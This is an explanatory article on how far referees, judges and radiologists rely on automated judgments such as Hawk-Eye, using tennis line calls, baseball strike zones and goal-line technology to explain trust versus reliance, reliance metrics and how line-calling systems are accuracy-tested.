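# How far referees and other decision-makers should rely on automated judgments, and how far they do

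## Where machines now judge, and the words used to discuss it

An automated judgment is a machine's ruling, score or measurement on a case that a person would otherwise judge. Such judgments are common in professional sport. Camera systems call the lines at most large tennis tournaments and rule on disputed pitches in Major League Baseball, and football referees receive measurements of offside. Outside sport, some judges see a computed risk score before they decide on bail, and some radiologists see a program's reading of a scan next to the scan. In each setting, somebody has to decide how far the people in charge should act on the machine's output. Researchers have begun to answer the separate, factual question of how far they do.

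### One call at Wimbledon

In the Wimbledon men's final on 8 July 2007, Rafael Nadal hit a deep shot against Roger Federer at 30–30 in the third game of the fourth set. Nearly everyone saw it land long, including Nadal, according to The New York Sun's *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth*. The officials called it out. Nadal used a challenge, one of the limited number of reviews each player can request, and the camera system Hawk-Eye put the ball 1 mm inside the edge of the baseline. The review gave Nadal a break point, which he converted for a 3–0 lead. Federer asked the umpire, Carlos Ramos, to turn the system off, and Ramos declined. Federer later told reporters that Ramos had also seen the ball out (Reuters, 2007).

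The 1 mm came from a series of steps that starts before the match. Technicians first survey the court, because courts are not flat. Paul Hawkins, who invented Hawk-Eye, told the Sun that one part of a court could be two centimetres higher than another. During play, up to ten cameras film the ball. *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) outlines the remaining steps. Software finds the centre of the ball in each camera's image, then combines the images to place the ball in three dimensions (triangulation). It repeats this for every frame and joins the positions into a path. It uses the path to compute the patch of court that the ball touched, and a graphic shows that patch against the line.

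The graphic is drawn from a calculation. No camera films continuously, so the software has to estimate the ball's position between frames. The sociologists Collins and Evans stress this in *You cannot be serious!* (2008), where they also worry that viewers will take the animation for exactly what happened. Hawk-Eye's makers gave its average error as 3.6 mm, more than three times the margin in Nadal's call. For the sake of calculation, Collins and Evans assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, which makes the standard deviation about 4.5 mm. On that assumption, when the system shows a ball 1 mm in, there is roughly a 40% chance that it was out.

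Hawkins was much more confident. He told the Sun that he could not guarantee the call, but that the ball was almost certainly in. A ball can graze the line and slide before it lifts off, and television replays tend to catch it as it leaves the ground, when it is already past the line. Either the machine made a small measurement error or the humans were misled by a regular illusion. Hawk-Eye had not had the disk space to keep all the images that might have helped show which. Collins wanted such graphics to include error bars. Hawkins replied, in IEEE Spectrum's *Hawkeye in the crosshairs at Wimbledon again*, that everyone in sport wants uncertainty removed.

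### Four arrangements

At Wimbledon in 2007 the machine checked a call that a person had already made. It could have entered the decision earlier, or replaced the person. Four arrangements cover most of the cases that researchers have studied:

1. *Automated advice.* The machine's output reaches a human before the human decides, as when a judge reads a defendant's risk score before a bail hearing.
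2. *Automated review.* The human decides first and a machine can then reverse the call, as Hawk-Eye has done on tennis players' challenges since March 2006.
3. *Evidence for a human reviewer.* Machines supply pictures or measurements and another official interprets them, which is the job of football's video assistant referee.
4. *Full automation.* The machine makes the call and no human makes one first, as with balls and strikes in the Korean professional baseball league since 2024.

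*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) places review between recommendations and full automation. A judge who receives a risk score as a recommendation knows it when deciding on bail and may ignore it. Under review, a line judge calls the ball without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading and cannot refuse a reversal, which is shown to the crowd on a large screen. Because Hawk-Eye gives the line judge no information about the ball before the first call, it can affect that call only through the prospect of correction.

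The same equipment can serve in several of these arrangements. Broadcasters began using Hawk-Eye in 2002 to enhance commentary, according to Scientific American's *Working Knowledge*, four years before it affected any call in a match. By 2022 it had replaced all the line judges at the US Open, with a recorded voice shouting the calls, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. Wimbledon followed in 2025. Recently Heard's *Tennis Adopted Electronic Line Calling On Clay And Created A Ball-mark Monster* (2026) reports that three of the four Grand Slam tournaments now use fully automated line calling, while the French Open keeps its line judges.

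Baseball shows even more plainly that the arrangement is the rule-makers' choice and is not dictated by the accuracy of the cameras. Korea automated every ball-strike call at once. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge system that Major League Baseball adopted in 2026. The umpire still calls each pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may ask for a machine check. Even full automation leaves some work for officials. At Wimbledon, a qualified umpire watches the tracking and camera feeds for each court and can advise the chair umpire if something unexpected happens, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point*.

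### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for how people deal with machines comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed that research and distinguished two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms. When the condition to be detected is rare, most alerts from even a fairly accurate alarm will be false, and operators stop heeding it.

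*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

Lee and See's paper also separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person acts on the machine's output. Trust encourages reliance, but whether it leads to reliance also depends on factors such as workload, time pressure and the person's confidence in their own skill.

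Rules can also require officials to rely on a particular automated judgment they don't trust. In Dubai in March 2007, the Russian tennis player Youzhny challenged a call at set point against Nadal. Hawk-Eye's reconstruction showed the ball skimming the line, but the ball had left a visible mark outside it. In the press account that Collins and Evans reproduce, Nadal recalled telling the chair umpire, Roland Herfel, that the ball was out, and Herfel answering that he knew. Herfel applied Hawk-Eye's ruling anyway, because officials had to. Youzhny had seen the mark too, but said he challenged because the point was very important.

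So a survey that asks officials whether they trust a system and a count of how often they follow it measure different things, and neither can substitute for the other. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) criticises researchers for distinguishing trust from reliance in theory but measuring both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the machine.

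Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both labels apply to individual cases, in hindsight. Even a sensible person will do some of each, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. A reasonable standard is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the machine only in the cases where it is more likely to be right.

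Lee and See used "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches a machine's capability, and "resolution" to mean how finely that trust follows differences in capability. An umpire might correctly believe that a system is right 95% of the time, yet trust a reading 1 mm from the line as much as one 30 mm from it. The umpire's trust is right on average but has poor resolution, and if reliance follows trust, the umpire will rely on the system too much for close calls.

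Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Over-reliance is the result of this habit when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who signs off a program's correct reading without looking at the scan shows automation bias, even though no error follows. Herfel did not show it, because he doubted the output but had no power to act on his doubt. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that human operators often under-use automated aids and also often rely on them too much. If that is right, a campaign to raise trust in all automated aids would reduce under-use but increase over-reliance.

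### Criterion and sensitivity

Whether people should rely on a machine depends partly on how good the human alternative is, and an error count alone is a poor measure of a human official.

Suppose 200 balls land evenly across a strip that extends 50 mm on either side of a line. One umpire has perfect eyesight but thinks the line is 10 mm farther out than it is. She wrongly calls "in" on the 20 balls that land in those 10 mm, so all her mistakes are in the same direction. Another umpire knows where the line is but can't see clearly within 10 mm of it on either side. He guesses on the 40 balls that land there and gets about 20 wrong, ten in each direction.

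The two umpires make the same number of mistakes, but the same advice will not help both. If the first umpire moves her boundary in by 10 mm, she makes no mistakes. If the second moves his out by 5 mm, he still makes about 20, but now about 15 are wrong "in" calls and five are wrong "out" calls.

The point at which an official switches from one call to the other is the *criterion*. How sharply the official separates cases on the two sides of that point is *sensitivity*. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Lee, Han and colleagues turn them into two numbers for each edge of baseball's strike zone, the area that a pitch must touch to count as a strike. Leaving out their adjustments for game situation and other influences, the model is

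$$\Pr(\text{strike call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+\alpha)/\sigma}}$$

*d* is how far inside the edge the pitch passes, in inches, with negative values for pitches outside. α is how far outside the edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is the width of the blur. A pitch exactly on the umpire's boundary has an even chance of being called a strike. Moving from σ outside that boundary to σ inside it raises the chance from about 27% to about 73%, so a smaller σ means more consistent calls. The first umpire in the picture has an α of 10 mm and a σ close to zero, while the second has an α of zero and a larger σ.

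Real officials show both a blur and a lean. The psychologist George Mather found that line judges and players can place the bounce of a ball travelling at up to 50 metres per second to within a few centimetres (University of Sussex, 2008). That is impressive, but far too coarse for a ball that misses by 5 mm. Almog and colleagues estimate that, in matches without review, officials called "in" on only about 43% of the balls that landed within 20 mm of a line on either side. Research on how people see moving objects is consistent with this lean towards "out". A review system could shift the lean without improving anyone's eyesight, and the overall error rate might barely change.

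Collins and Evans similarly distinguish systematic errors, which push the same way each time, from random ones. They propose that machines should remove officials' random errors but reproduce the systematic ones. They reason that if officials have always called a skidding ball out, tennis becomes a slightly different game once a machine calls it in. This treats the traditional criterion as part of the game, and better cameras cannot settle whether it is.

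### Why sport is a useful test

Tennis players challenge the calls that look wrong to them, so the share of challenged calls that are reversed depends at least as much on the players' choices as on the officials' accuracy. The Sun reported that by August 2007 review had reversed 859 of the 2,262 calls challenged on the men's tour, or about 38%, and imagined the outcry if baseball's umpires got 40% of balls and strikes wrong. But players challenged calls on only about 2.6% of points in the tournaments whose challenge records Almog and colleagues use.

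Hawk-Eye's files avoid this problem because the system logged every bounce, whether or not anyone objected, and at some tournaments it did so before challenges were introduced. Almog and colleagues assembled 474,097 bounces from 698 men's matches. The files give the landing spot but not the official's call, so the researchers worked out the calls from challenge records and the course of play. For example, if a ball landed out and the rally went on for at least three more strokes, the officials must have treated it as in. In the tournaments with challenges, review corrected 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls on balls within 100 mm of a line. Most of the mistakes stood, and the challenge records alone would not have revealed them.

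When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Even someone who knew could not call the detention a mistake without weighing the risks of release against the harms of jail, and the judge may have known something that the risk score left out. A line call depends only on where the ball landed. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust presupposes some way of telling which outputs are correct, and that it suits well-defined problems much better than those in which the goals and options are unsettled. By that standard tennis is close to an ideal case, which is a reason to be cautious about applying findings from tennis to courtrooms.

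Even in tennis, researchers usually use the machine's own measurement as the reference answer, against which they mark a call right or wrong. Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth because its average error is 3.6 mm. That is safe for a ball 50 mm out. But a data set built this way would list the officials' first call on a ball like Nadal's as an error, even though there is a fair chance that they had it right.

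## How much reliance a machine's judgment deserves

A person who is free to choose between a machine's judgment and their own should follow the machine when, given everything known about the case, its judgment has the lower expected harm. Expected harm is the chance that a judgment is wrong multiplied by the harm done if it is. In most line calls a wrong "in" does about as much harm as a wrong "out", so the person should follow whichever judgment is more likely to be right.

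The rule compares two judgments, so doubt about the machine does not by itself justify overriding it. On Collins and Evans's assumption, Hawk-Eye's reading of Nadal's ball at Wimbledon had only about a 60% chance of being right. But the officials could not see precisely enough for their own judgment to be of much use so close to the edge, so Hawk-Eye's reading was still the best estimate available.

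### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose an official and a machine each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 870, only the official in 30, only the machine in 90, and neither in 10. The official is therefore right in 900 cases and the machine in 960. They agree in 880 cases, so whether the official defers to the machine matters only in the other 120. An official who always chose correctly in those would be right in 990 cases overall.

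The machine is right in 96% of all cases but in only 75% of the disagreements (90 of 120). An official who has just disagreed with it needs the second figure, which cannot be calculated from the two overall accuracy rates because it also depends on how far the official's and the machine's errors overlap. For example, an official might be right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a machine in 960. If both are right in 900 cases and the machine alone in another 60, the machine is right in every disagreement and no override could help. If both are right in 860, the official alone in 40 and the machine alone in 100, the machine is right in only 71% of disagreements.

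If the official knows nothing else about the 120 cases, the best policy is to follow the machine in all of them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if the machine's errors are random, with no pattern anyone can detect, people should always follow it when it is better on average and never when it is worse. Judging case by case can help only if some of the errors are systematic, so that a person might recognise them.

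When the official and the machine disagree, the odds start at 3 to 1 that the machine is right. To justify an override, the official therefore needs a clue that is more than three times as common in the cases where the official is right as in those where the machine is. Suppose the official had an unusually clear view in 24 of the 30 disagreements that the official gets right, and in 16 of the 90 that the machine gets right. Those rates are 80% and 18%, a ratio of 4.5, so a clear view is enough to justify an override. An official who overrides the machine in those 40 cases and follows it in the other 80 scores 968, eight more than the machine alone.

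This official still makes 22 mistakes that a perfect chooser would avoid, rejecting 16 correct readings and accepting six wrong ones, but nobody could have done better with that clue.

An official's feeling of certainty is a clue only if it is more common when the official is right than when the official is wrong. Officials also should not count the same evidence twice. A judge makes this mistake by raising a defendant's estimated risk because of a criminal record that the risk score already takes into account. The ball mark in Youzhny's match in Dubai was a better kind of clue, because Hawk-Eye does not use such marks. Whether the rules should allow officials to act on such clues is a separate question.

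### Two officials with the same agreement rate

Two officials might each follow the machine in 80% of the disagreements, or 96 of the 120. One does so at random. He follows it in 72 of the 90 cases where it is right and keeps his own call in six of the 30 where he is right. He scores 948, which is lower than if he had left everything to the machine. The other is selective. She follows the machine in 85 of the 90 cases where it is right and in 11 of the 30 where it is wrong, and scores 974.

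Both end up agreeing with the machine on 976 calls out of 1,000, so their agreement rate does not show which of them has calibrated reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing with ten decisions. If a machine is right on seven and a person follows it on seven, the person can get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven they follow.

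They also show that a person who follows a machine of accuracy *a* in less than 2*a* − 1 of all cases is certain to do worse than the machine alone. For a machine that is right 96% of the time, this limit is 92%. Such a machine makes 40 errors in 1,000 calls, so if someone overrides more than 80 calls, at most 40 of those overrides can correct an error, and more than 40 must introduce one. A person who stays above the limit can still do worse than the machine, as the random official shows.

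Researchers still report agreement rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the machine, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither rate measures whether people agreed or switched when they should have. The review probably understates how often researchers rely on these rates, because it excluded studies that had no better measure.

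### Correct acceptance and correct rejection

Schemmer and colleagues' remedy is to use two rates and to count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the machine's:

$$\text{correct acceptance} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, machine right, person switches}}{\text{person first wrong, machine right}}$$

$$\text{correct rejection} = \frac{\text{person first right, machine wrong, person stays}}{\text{person first right, machine wrong}}$$

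Correct acceptance is also called relative AI reliance, and correct rejection is also called relative self-reliance. The random official has a correct acceptance rate of 80% and a correct rejection rate of 20%. The selective official has a correct acceptance rate of 94% and a correct rejection rate of 63%.

An older method counts all correct advice, including advice that confirmed what the person already thought. By that method, the random official accepts 942 of the machine's 960 correct calls, or 98%, but this figure is inflated because the official already agreed with 870 of them and had no decision to make. As Raees and Papangelis describe it, the method also counts the ten cases where both the official and the machine were wrong as over-reliance, even though the official would have made those mistakes without the machine.

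The two rates are informative only as a pair, because someone who never switches has a perfect correct-rejection rate. If someone switches equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, the two rates add up to 100%, as the random official's do.

This check changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a program's verdict and could then revise their answers. The researchers picked reviews so that the program was right on half of them. Among people who saw only the verdict, correct acceptance was 29.6% and correct rejection 71.9%. These participants therefore switched in about 30% of the cases where the program was right and about 28% of the cases where it was wrong. They mostly stuck to their first answers and showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad, although the researchers took the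 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

Later experiments give further reason to keep the two rates separate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised correct acceptance but lowered correct rejection. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score by two to four percentage points without making people better at telling right advice from wrong.

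Calculating both rates requires an answer that the person gave before seeing the machine's. Tennis officials under a challenge system routinely give one. A judge who reads the risk score before the hearing does not, so researchers have to find another way to estimate what the judge would have decided alone.

### Separating how often from which cases

The random official accepts the machine's wrong calls 24 times and rejects its right ones 18 times, so he seems to rely on it too much. But he would score 12 more if he followed it every time, which suggests that he relies on it too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in the research literature and built their method to remove it.

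They define the reliance level γ as the probability that the person's final action *a* matches the machine's recommendation, given that the two recommendations differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr(a = y_M \mid y_M \neq y_H)$$

The machine's recommendation is *y*<sub>M</sub> and the person's own is *y*<sub>H</sub>. A scoring rule *S* gives each decision a payoff that depends on the true answer *y*. The simplest rule gives one point for a correct call. Four scores follow from it.

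The *baseline* is what someone would earn by always following the better of the two recommenders:

$$R_0 = \max\{\,\mathbb{E}[S(y_H, y)],\ \mathbb{E}[S(y_M, y)]\,\}$$

The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information *v* about each case, knows how likely each recommender is to be right given that information, and picks accordingly:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\,\mathbb{E}[S(y_H, y)\mid v],\ \mathbb{E}[S(y_M, y)\mid v]\,\}\big]$$

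The *mis-reliant benchmark*, *R*<sub>m</sub>, is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the machine exactly as often as the real person did. *B* is the score that the real person earned. The most that a combination could add is Δ = *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>, and the shortfall splits in two:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{\Delta}$$

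In the 1,000-call example, suppose the available information is enough to identify the right answer every time. Then *R* is 990, *R*<sub>0</sub> is 960 and Δ is 30. Someone who must follow the machine in 96 disagreements does best by following it in the 90 where it is right and in six where it is wrong, so *R*<sub>m</sub> is 984. Both officials therefore have a reliance loss of 6/30, or 0.20. Their discrimination losses are 36/30 and 10/30.

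| Policy in the 120 disagreements | Follows machine | Correct calls | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own call | 0% | 900 | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0 |
| Follow at random | 80% | 948 | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Follow selectively | 80% | 974 | 94% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Always follow machine | 100% | 960 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
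| Choose perfectly | 75% | 990 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues call the ideal decision-maker's level of reliance, here 75%, the appropriate one. But it is appropriate only for someone who can tell which calls to override. If a league persuaded officials who always defer to the machine to reduce their reliance to 75%, and they chose which calls to override at random, their score would fall from 960 to 945.

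The benchmark also depends on what information is available. If the only clue is the clear view in the earlier example, *R* is 968 and the possible gain is eight calls, not 30. Researchers have to estimate the benchmark from data, which is hard when every case is different. For their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker knows the answers in the data, which sets the benchmark too high and counts some unavoidable errors as poor discrimination. They checked their conclusions with a cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

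With this method they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from a program about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the program too much. Participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so general advice to be more sceptical would have helped them little.

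The method has limits, some of which its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that the person picks one of two recommendations, which doesn't fit a judge who reads a risk estimate of 40%, whose own estimate is 20%, and who settles on 30%. Discrimination loss can come from misjudging the machine or from misjudging oneself, and the formula doesn't separate the two. Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about unsettled problems to this method, because it assumes the payoffs are known.

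### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose a program marks a scan as clear but a radiologist sees something suspicious. Suppose also that the program is right in 75% of such disagreements, and that a missed cancer does five times as much harm as a needless follow-up test. If the harm of a needless test is 1, the expected harm is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 from following the program and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from following the radiologist. The patient should therefore have the test, even though the program is three times as likely as the radiologist to be right.

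Now reverse the roles, so that the program flags the scan and the radiologist sees nothing. If the program is again right 75% of the time, following it costs 0.25 and ignoring it costs 3.75. The same accuracy warrants reliance on the program's alarms but not on its reassurances. With *p* as the probability that the program is right, its "clear" verdict deserves to prevail over the radiologist's suspicion only if

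$$p > \frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{miss}} + c_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

which here is 5/6, or about 83%. Guo and colleagues' scoring rule can include such costs, whereas the acceptance and rejection rates treat all errors alike. A tennis player deciding whether to challenge a call has yet another cost to consider, because a failed challenge uses up one of a limited number.

### Do trust and reliance come apart in the data?

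Benk and Sokol complain that researchers measure trust and reliance in much the same way. If they are right, the distinction may have no practical use. Their complaint is true of some studies. In a 2019 experiment that Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the program's answer, which cannot show whether people's attitudes changed.

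Studies that measure trust and reliance separately find that they are related, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on the system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the words behind the program's verdict raised correct acceptance from 29.6% to 38.9%, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale, so a trust survey would not have detected the change. The overlap between the two concepts is therefore a fault in how some researchers measure trust, and a good reason to observe behaviour directly. Researchers who do so still need to count right and wrong advice separately to show whether reliance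 was warranted.

### Would it be better always to defer?

In the example, simply adopting the machine's answer beats the random official by 12 calls. Many real combinations of people and machines have the same problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the machine alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. An automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts the shortfall at 0.35 across 171 comparisons, although combinations still clearly beat people working alone.

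The result depends on whether the person or the machine is the better judge. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 data show a gain of 0.46 when the person was better and a loss of 0.54 when the machine was. This is strong evidence for deferring by default to a machine that clearly outperforms the officials. In Lai and Tan's experiment, which also used hotel reviews, even ideal use of the participants' own judgments would barely have improved on the program.

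The averages are not a reliable guide to every setting. Results varied widely between experiments, and the comparison is with whichever of the two performed better, which an organisation may not know in advance. Many experiments also test people with no special knowledge of the task, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Their results may not apply to an experienced official who had a clear view of something the cameras missed.

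When all errors are equally serious, overrides are worth keeping only if more than half of them are right. The selective official overrides the machine 24 times and is right in 19, so she beats it by 14 calls. The random official also overrides it 24 times but is right in only six. Where a machine is better on average, anyone who wants to let officials overrule it should have to show how many of their overrides are right, which is usually possible in sports with a good reference answer.

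## How the accuracy of officiating systems is measured

To measure how often a line-calling system is right, testers need a reference answer from a separate and more precise instrument, because they can't tell from the system's output alone. The International Tennis Federation (ITF), which governs the sport worldwide, explains in *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) how its testers get this answer.

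### A tennis test, step by step

The ITF grades systems as Gold, Silver or Bronze. Gold systems are for top events such as the Grand Slams and the main professional tours, according to the ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025). The accuracy test for a Gold system works like this:

1. The maker installs the system on a court. Hard, grass and clay courts need separate tests, and a system that has passed only indoors earns approval only for indoor use.
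2. Testers choose at least five places along the lines and usually set up a ball cannon three to five metres from each. They need at least ten balls at each place that land within 100 mm of the line's outer edge.
3. A calibrated high-speed camera films every bounce. From this film, testers measure to the nearest millimetre where the ball touched the court, which gives them the reference answer.
4. Testers compare the system's output with the film. They work out how many balls it tracked, how many calls it got right, its average error at each place and its largest single error.

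To pass, the system's average error on any line should be no more than 5 mm, and no single error should exceed 10 mm. It should also get 100% of its calls right, but with a tolerance of 5 mm. If the film shows a ball 3 mm out and the system calls it in, that does not count as a wrong call. The lower grades have much looser limits:

| Grade | Correct calls within 25 mm of the line | Correct calls 25–100 mm from the line | Missed or clearly wrong calls allowed in live use |
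|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100%, with 5 mm tolerance | 100%, with 5 mm tolerance | 1 per 12 hours |
| Silver | 80% | 95% | 1 per 6 hours |
| Bronze | 75% on lines along the court, 65% on lines across it | 85% | 1 per 4 hours |

The ITF warns that ball marks, though a cheaper reference answer than a high-speed camera, can mislead. On clay, particles that the ball never touched may move, which makes the mark too large. On a hard court, the ball may touch the surface for some time before it presses hard enough to leave a mark, which makes the mark too small. Youzhny's match in Dubai was on a hard court, so the ball could have touched the line before it began to leave a mark, and the mark outside the line did not prove Hawk-Eye wrong.

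Tests with a cannon on an empty court also leave out much of what happens in a match, such as players blocking a camera's view. The ITF therefore adds staged rallies, practice matches and a tournament at which the system runs in the background. Finally, the system makes the calls at a live tournament, with line judges as a back-up. Auditors also check its calls in a sample of matches against ordinary video from one end of the court, and count a call as incorrect only if it was clearly wrong. These audits can catch breakdowns but not an error of 5 mm.

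The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists four Gold systems: Hawk-Eye, Foxtenn, IMG Arena's IMGA ELC and Bolt6's Sentinel. It gives the surfaces and settings for which each is approved, but no measured errors, so readers cannot tell from it by how much each system met the Gold standard.

Later checks are less independent and slightly more lenient. The maker runs them, while an official chooses the places and supervises. The maker's camera operator should have no direct contact with the person running the system. After *n* shots, normally 30, a Gold system passes if its score is below 10:

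$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{\text{average error in mm} + \text{number of errors over 10 mm} + \text{number of wrong calls}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A system with an average error of 3.6 mm and one error of 12 mm that did not change a call would score 8.4 and pass, but the 12 mm error would have exceeded the limit in the original test.

### How many calls are wrong, and which ones

In 2026, Almog and colleagues still cite Hawk-Eye's own figure of 3.6 mm for its average error, the same figure Collins and Evans used in 2008. Even if that figure is exactly right, very different systems could have the same average error.

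Two systems with the same average error of 3.6 mm can make different mistakes. One might place every ball 3.6 mm too far out, so every ball it showed 2 mm out would really have been in. The other might be wrong by 2 mm on 98 balls out of 100 and by 82 mm on the other two, so a few of its calls would be badly wrong.

A third possibility is Collins and Evans's bell curve centred on zero, which has a standard deviation σ of 3.6 × √(π/2), or about 4.5 mm. If balls are also equally likely to land at any distance close to the line, the chance that a ball measured *x* mm out was truly out is

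$$\Pr(\text{truly out} \mid \text{measured } x \text{ mm out}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is 67% for a ball measured 2 mm out, 87% at 5 mm and 99% at 10 mm. The doubt is therefore almost entirely confined to balls within a centimetre of the line.

In Almog and colleagues' data, only 0.70% of bounces fell within 20 mm on either side of a line. That is fewer than five of the about 679 bounces recorded per match.

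The average error is enough to estimate how many calls the system gets wrong. An error of 5 mm changes the call only if the ball landed in a particular 5 mm strip next to the line. The average width of this strip therefore equals the average error, 3.6 mm. If balls land evenly over the 40 mm zone, the system gets 9% of the calls in it wrong. If the system called every ball, it would make about 0.43 wrong calls per match, or roughly two in every five matches.

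This total does not depend on the bell curve. As long as balls land evenly over a wide enough area, all three systems get the same number of calls wrong, but they get different calls wrong. In the system with occasional 82 mm errors, those errors cause nearly half of the wrong calls, many of which spectators could see. The biased system's mistakes all go in the same direction, which would matter to a player who often aims for the lines. A tournament organiser can use the average to work out how many calls will be wrong, but a player who has just lost a point by 2 mm needs to know how the errors vary.

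The Gold limits suggest that the bell curve with a 4.5 mm standard deviation now overstates the errors. On that curve, about 2.7% of errors exceed 10 mm, so a system would break the 10 mm limit in about three out of four 50-shot tests. A Gold system must go through at least three such tests on hard courts. To pass a single test nine times in ten, a system with bell-curve errors would need an average error of about 2.6 mm. A system that passed all its tests therefore probably either has an average error below 3.6 mm or makes fewer large errors than the bell curve predicts. This inference is indirect, because the ITF committee can let a system move on while its maker fixes a problem, and cannon shots may be easier to track than match shots.

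### The certainty on the screen

The replay does not show how uncertain the measurement is. Its edges are equally sharp whether the ball was 1 mm or 100 mm from the line. Collins and Evans argued that such displays encourage viewers to overestimate how well technology can settle human disagreements. They wanted the graphics to include error bars, a stated level of confidence and something like a health warning.

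Hawkins replied that everyone in sport wants uncertainty removed, which is a fair point about the ruling. A match needs one answer, so if the best estimate is that the ball was out, the right call is "out", whether or not the screen also shows a 67% probability. (Cricket does leave a margin in which the umpire's call stands.) But Collins and Evans were also criticising the picture on the screen, and a sport can have final rulings while publishing how often they are likely to be wrong.

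A better objection to their proposal is that nobody can calculate an accurate percentage without knowing how the errors vary in match conditions. The 67% above assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, and with the biased system the correct figure would be 0%. To display confidence levels, a league would first need many more independent measurements than a pass-or-fail test requires.

The ITF asks makers on its application form whether their software can display its accuracy, but does not require this for approval. Under its approval requirements, a Gold review system's replay should be good enough to confirm the automated decision visually, and it may use virtual images. A virtual image made from the same calculation as the call will match the call even when both are wrong.

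Football's offside animations have the same problem. They use the same position data as the decisions, so they reproduce any errors in those data. FIFA (2022), the sport's world governing body, nevertheless promised an animation that "perfectly details the position of the players' limbs".

### Tests in football

Goal-line technology has to determine whether the whole ball has crossed the line, and it sends the answer to the officials' watches within one second. FIFA describes two kinds of system. One uses cameras, and the other uses magnetic fields to locate a ball with electronics inside it.

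Early standards for goal-line technology allowed for noticeable error. In the first phase of tests set out by football's rule-making body, IFAB (2011), a system had to judge every free shot at goal correctly. In a test with the ball on a sled, however, it had to be correct only 90% of the time, within a tolerance of 3 cm. After the 2012 European Championship, the German federation's head of refereeing, Herbert Fandel, said a 3 cm margin was still too high (FourFourTwo, *German FA lukewarm over goal-line technology*).

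FIFA says it now certifies a system first, then has each stadium's installation tested to check that it performs equally well there. Labosport's *About Goal Line Technology* describes the company's annual stadium tests, which use ball cannons and calibrated video at 2,000 frames per second and include shots that are hard for the cameras to see. At that frame rate, a ball travelling at 30 metres per second moves 15 mm between frames, so even this reference measurement has limited precision unless the testers estimate positions between frames.

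Before the 2014 World Cup, goal-line technology had to make correct calls on about 2,400 incidents in stadium tests, according to Power Systems Design's *Goal-line technology in the spotlight at FIFA* (2014). If a system gets 2,400 independent cases right, its true error rate on similar cases could still be as high as about one in 800, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rate in matches should be lower, because few shots are as difficult as those testers choose.

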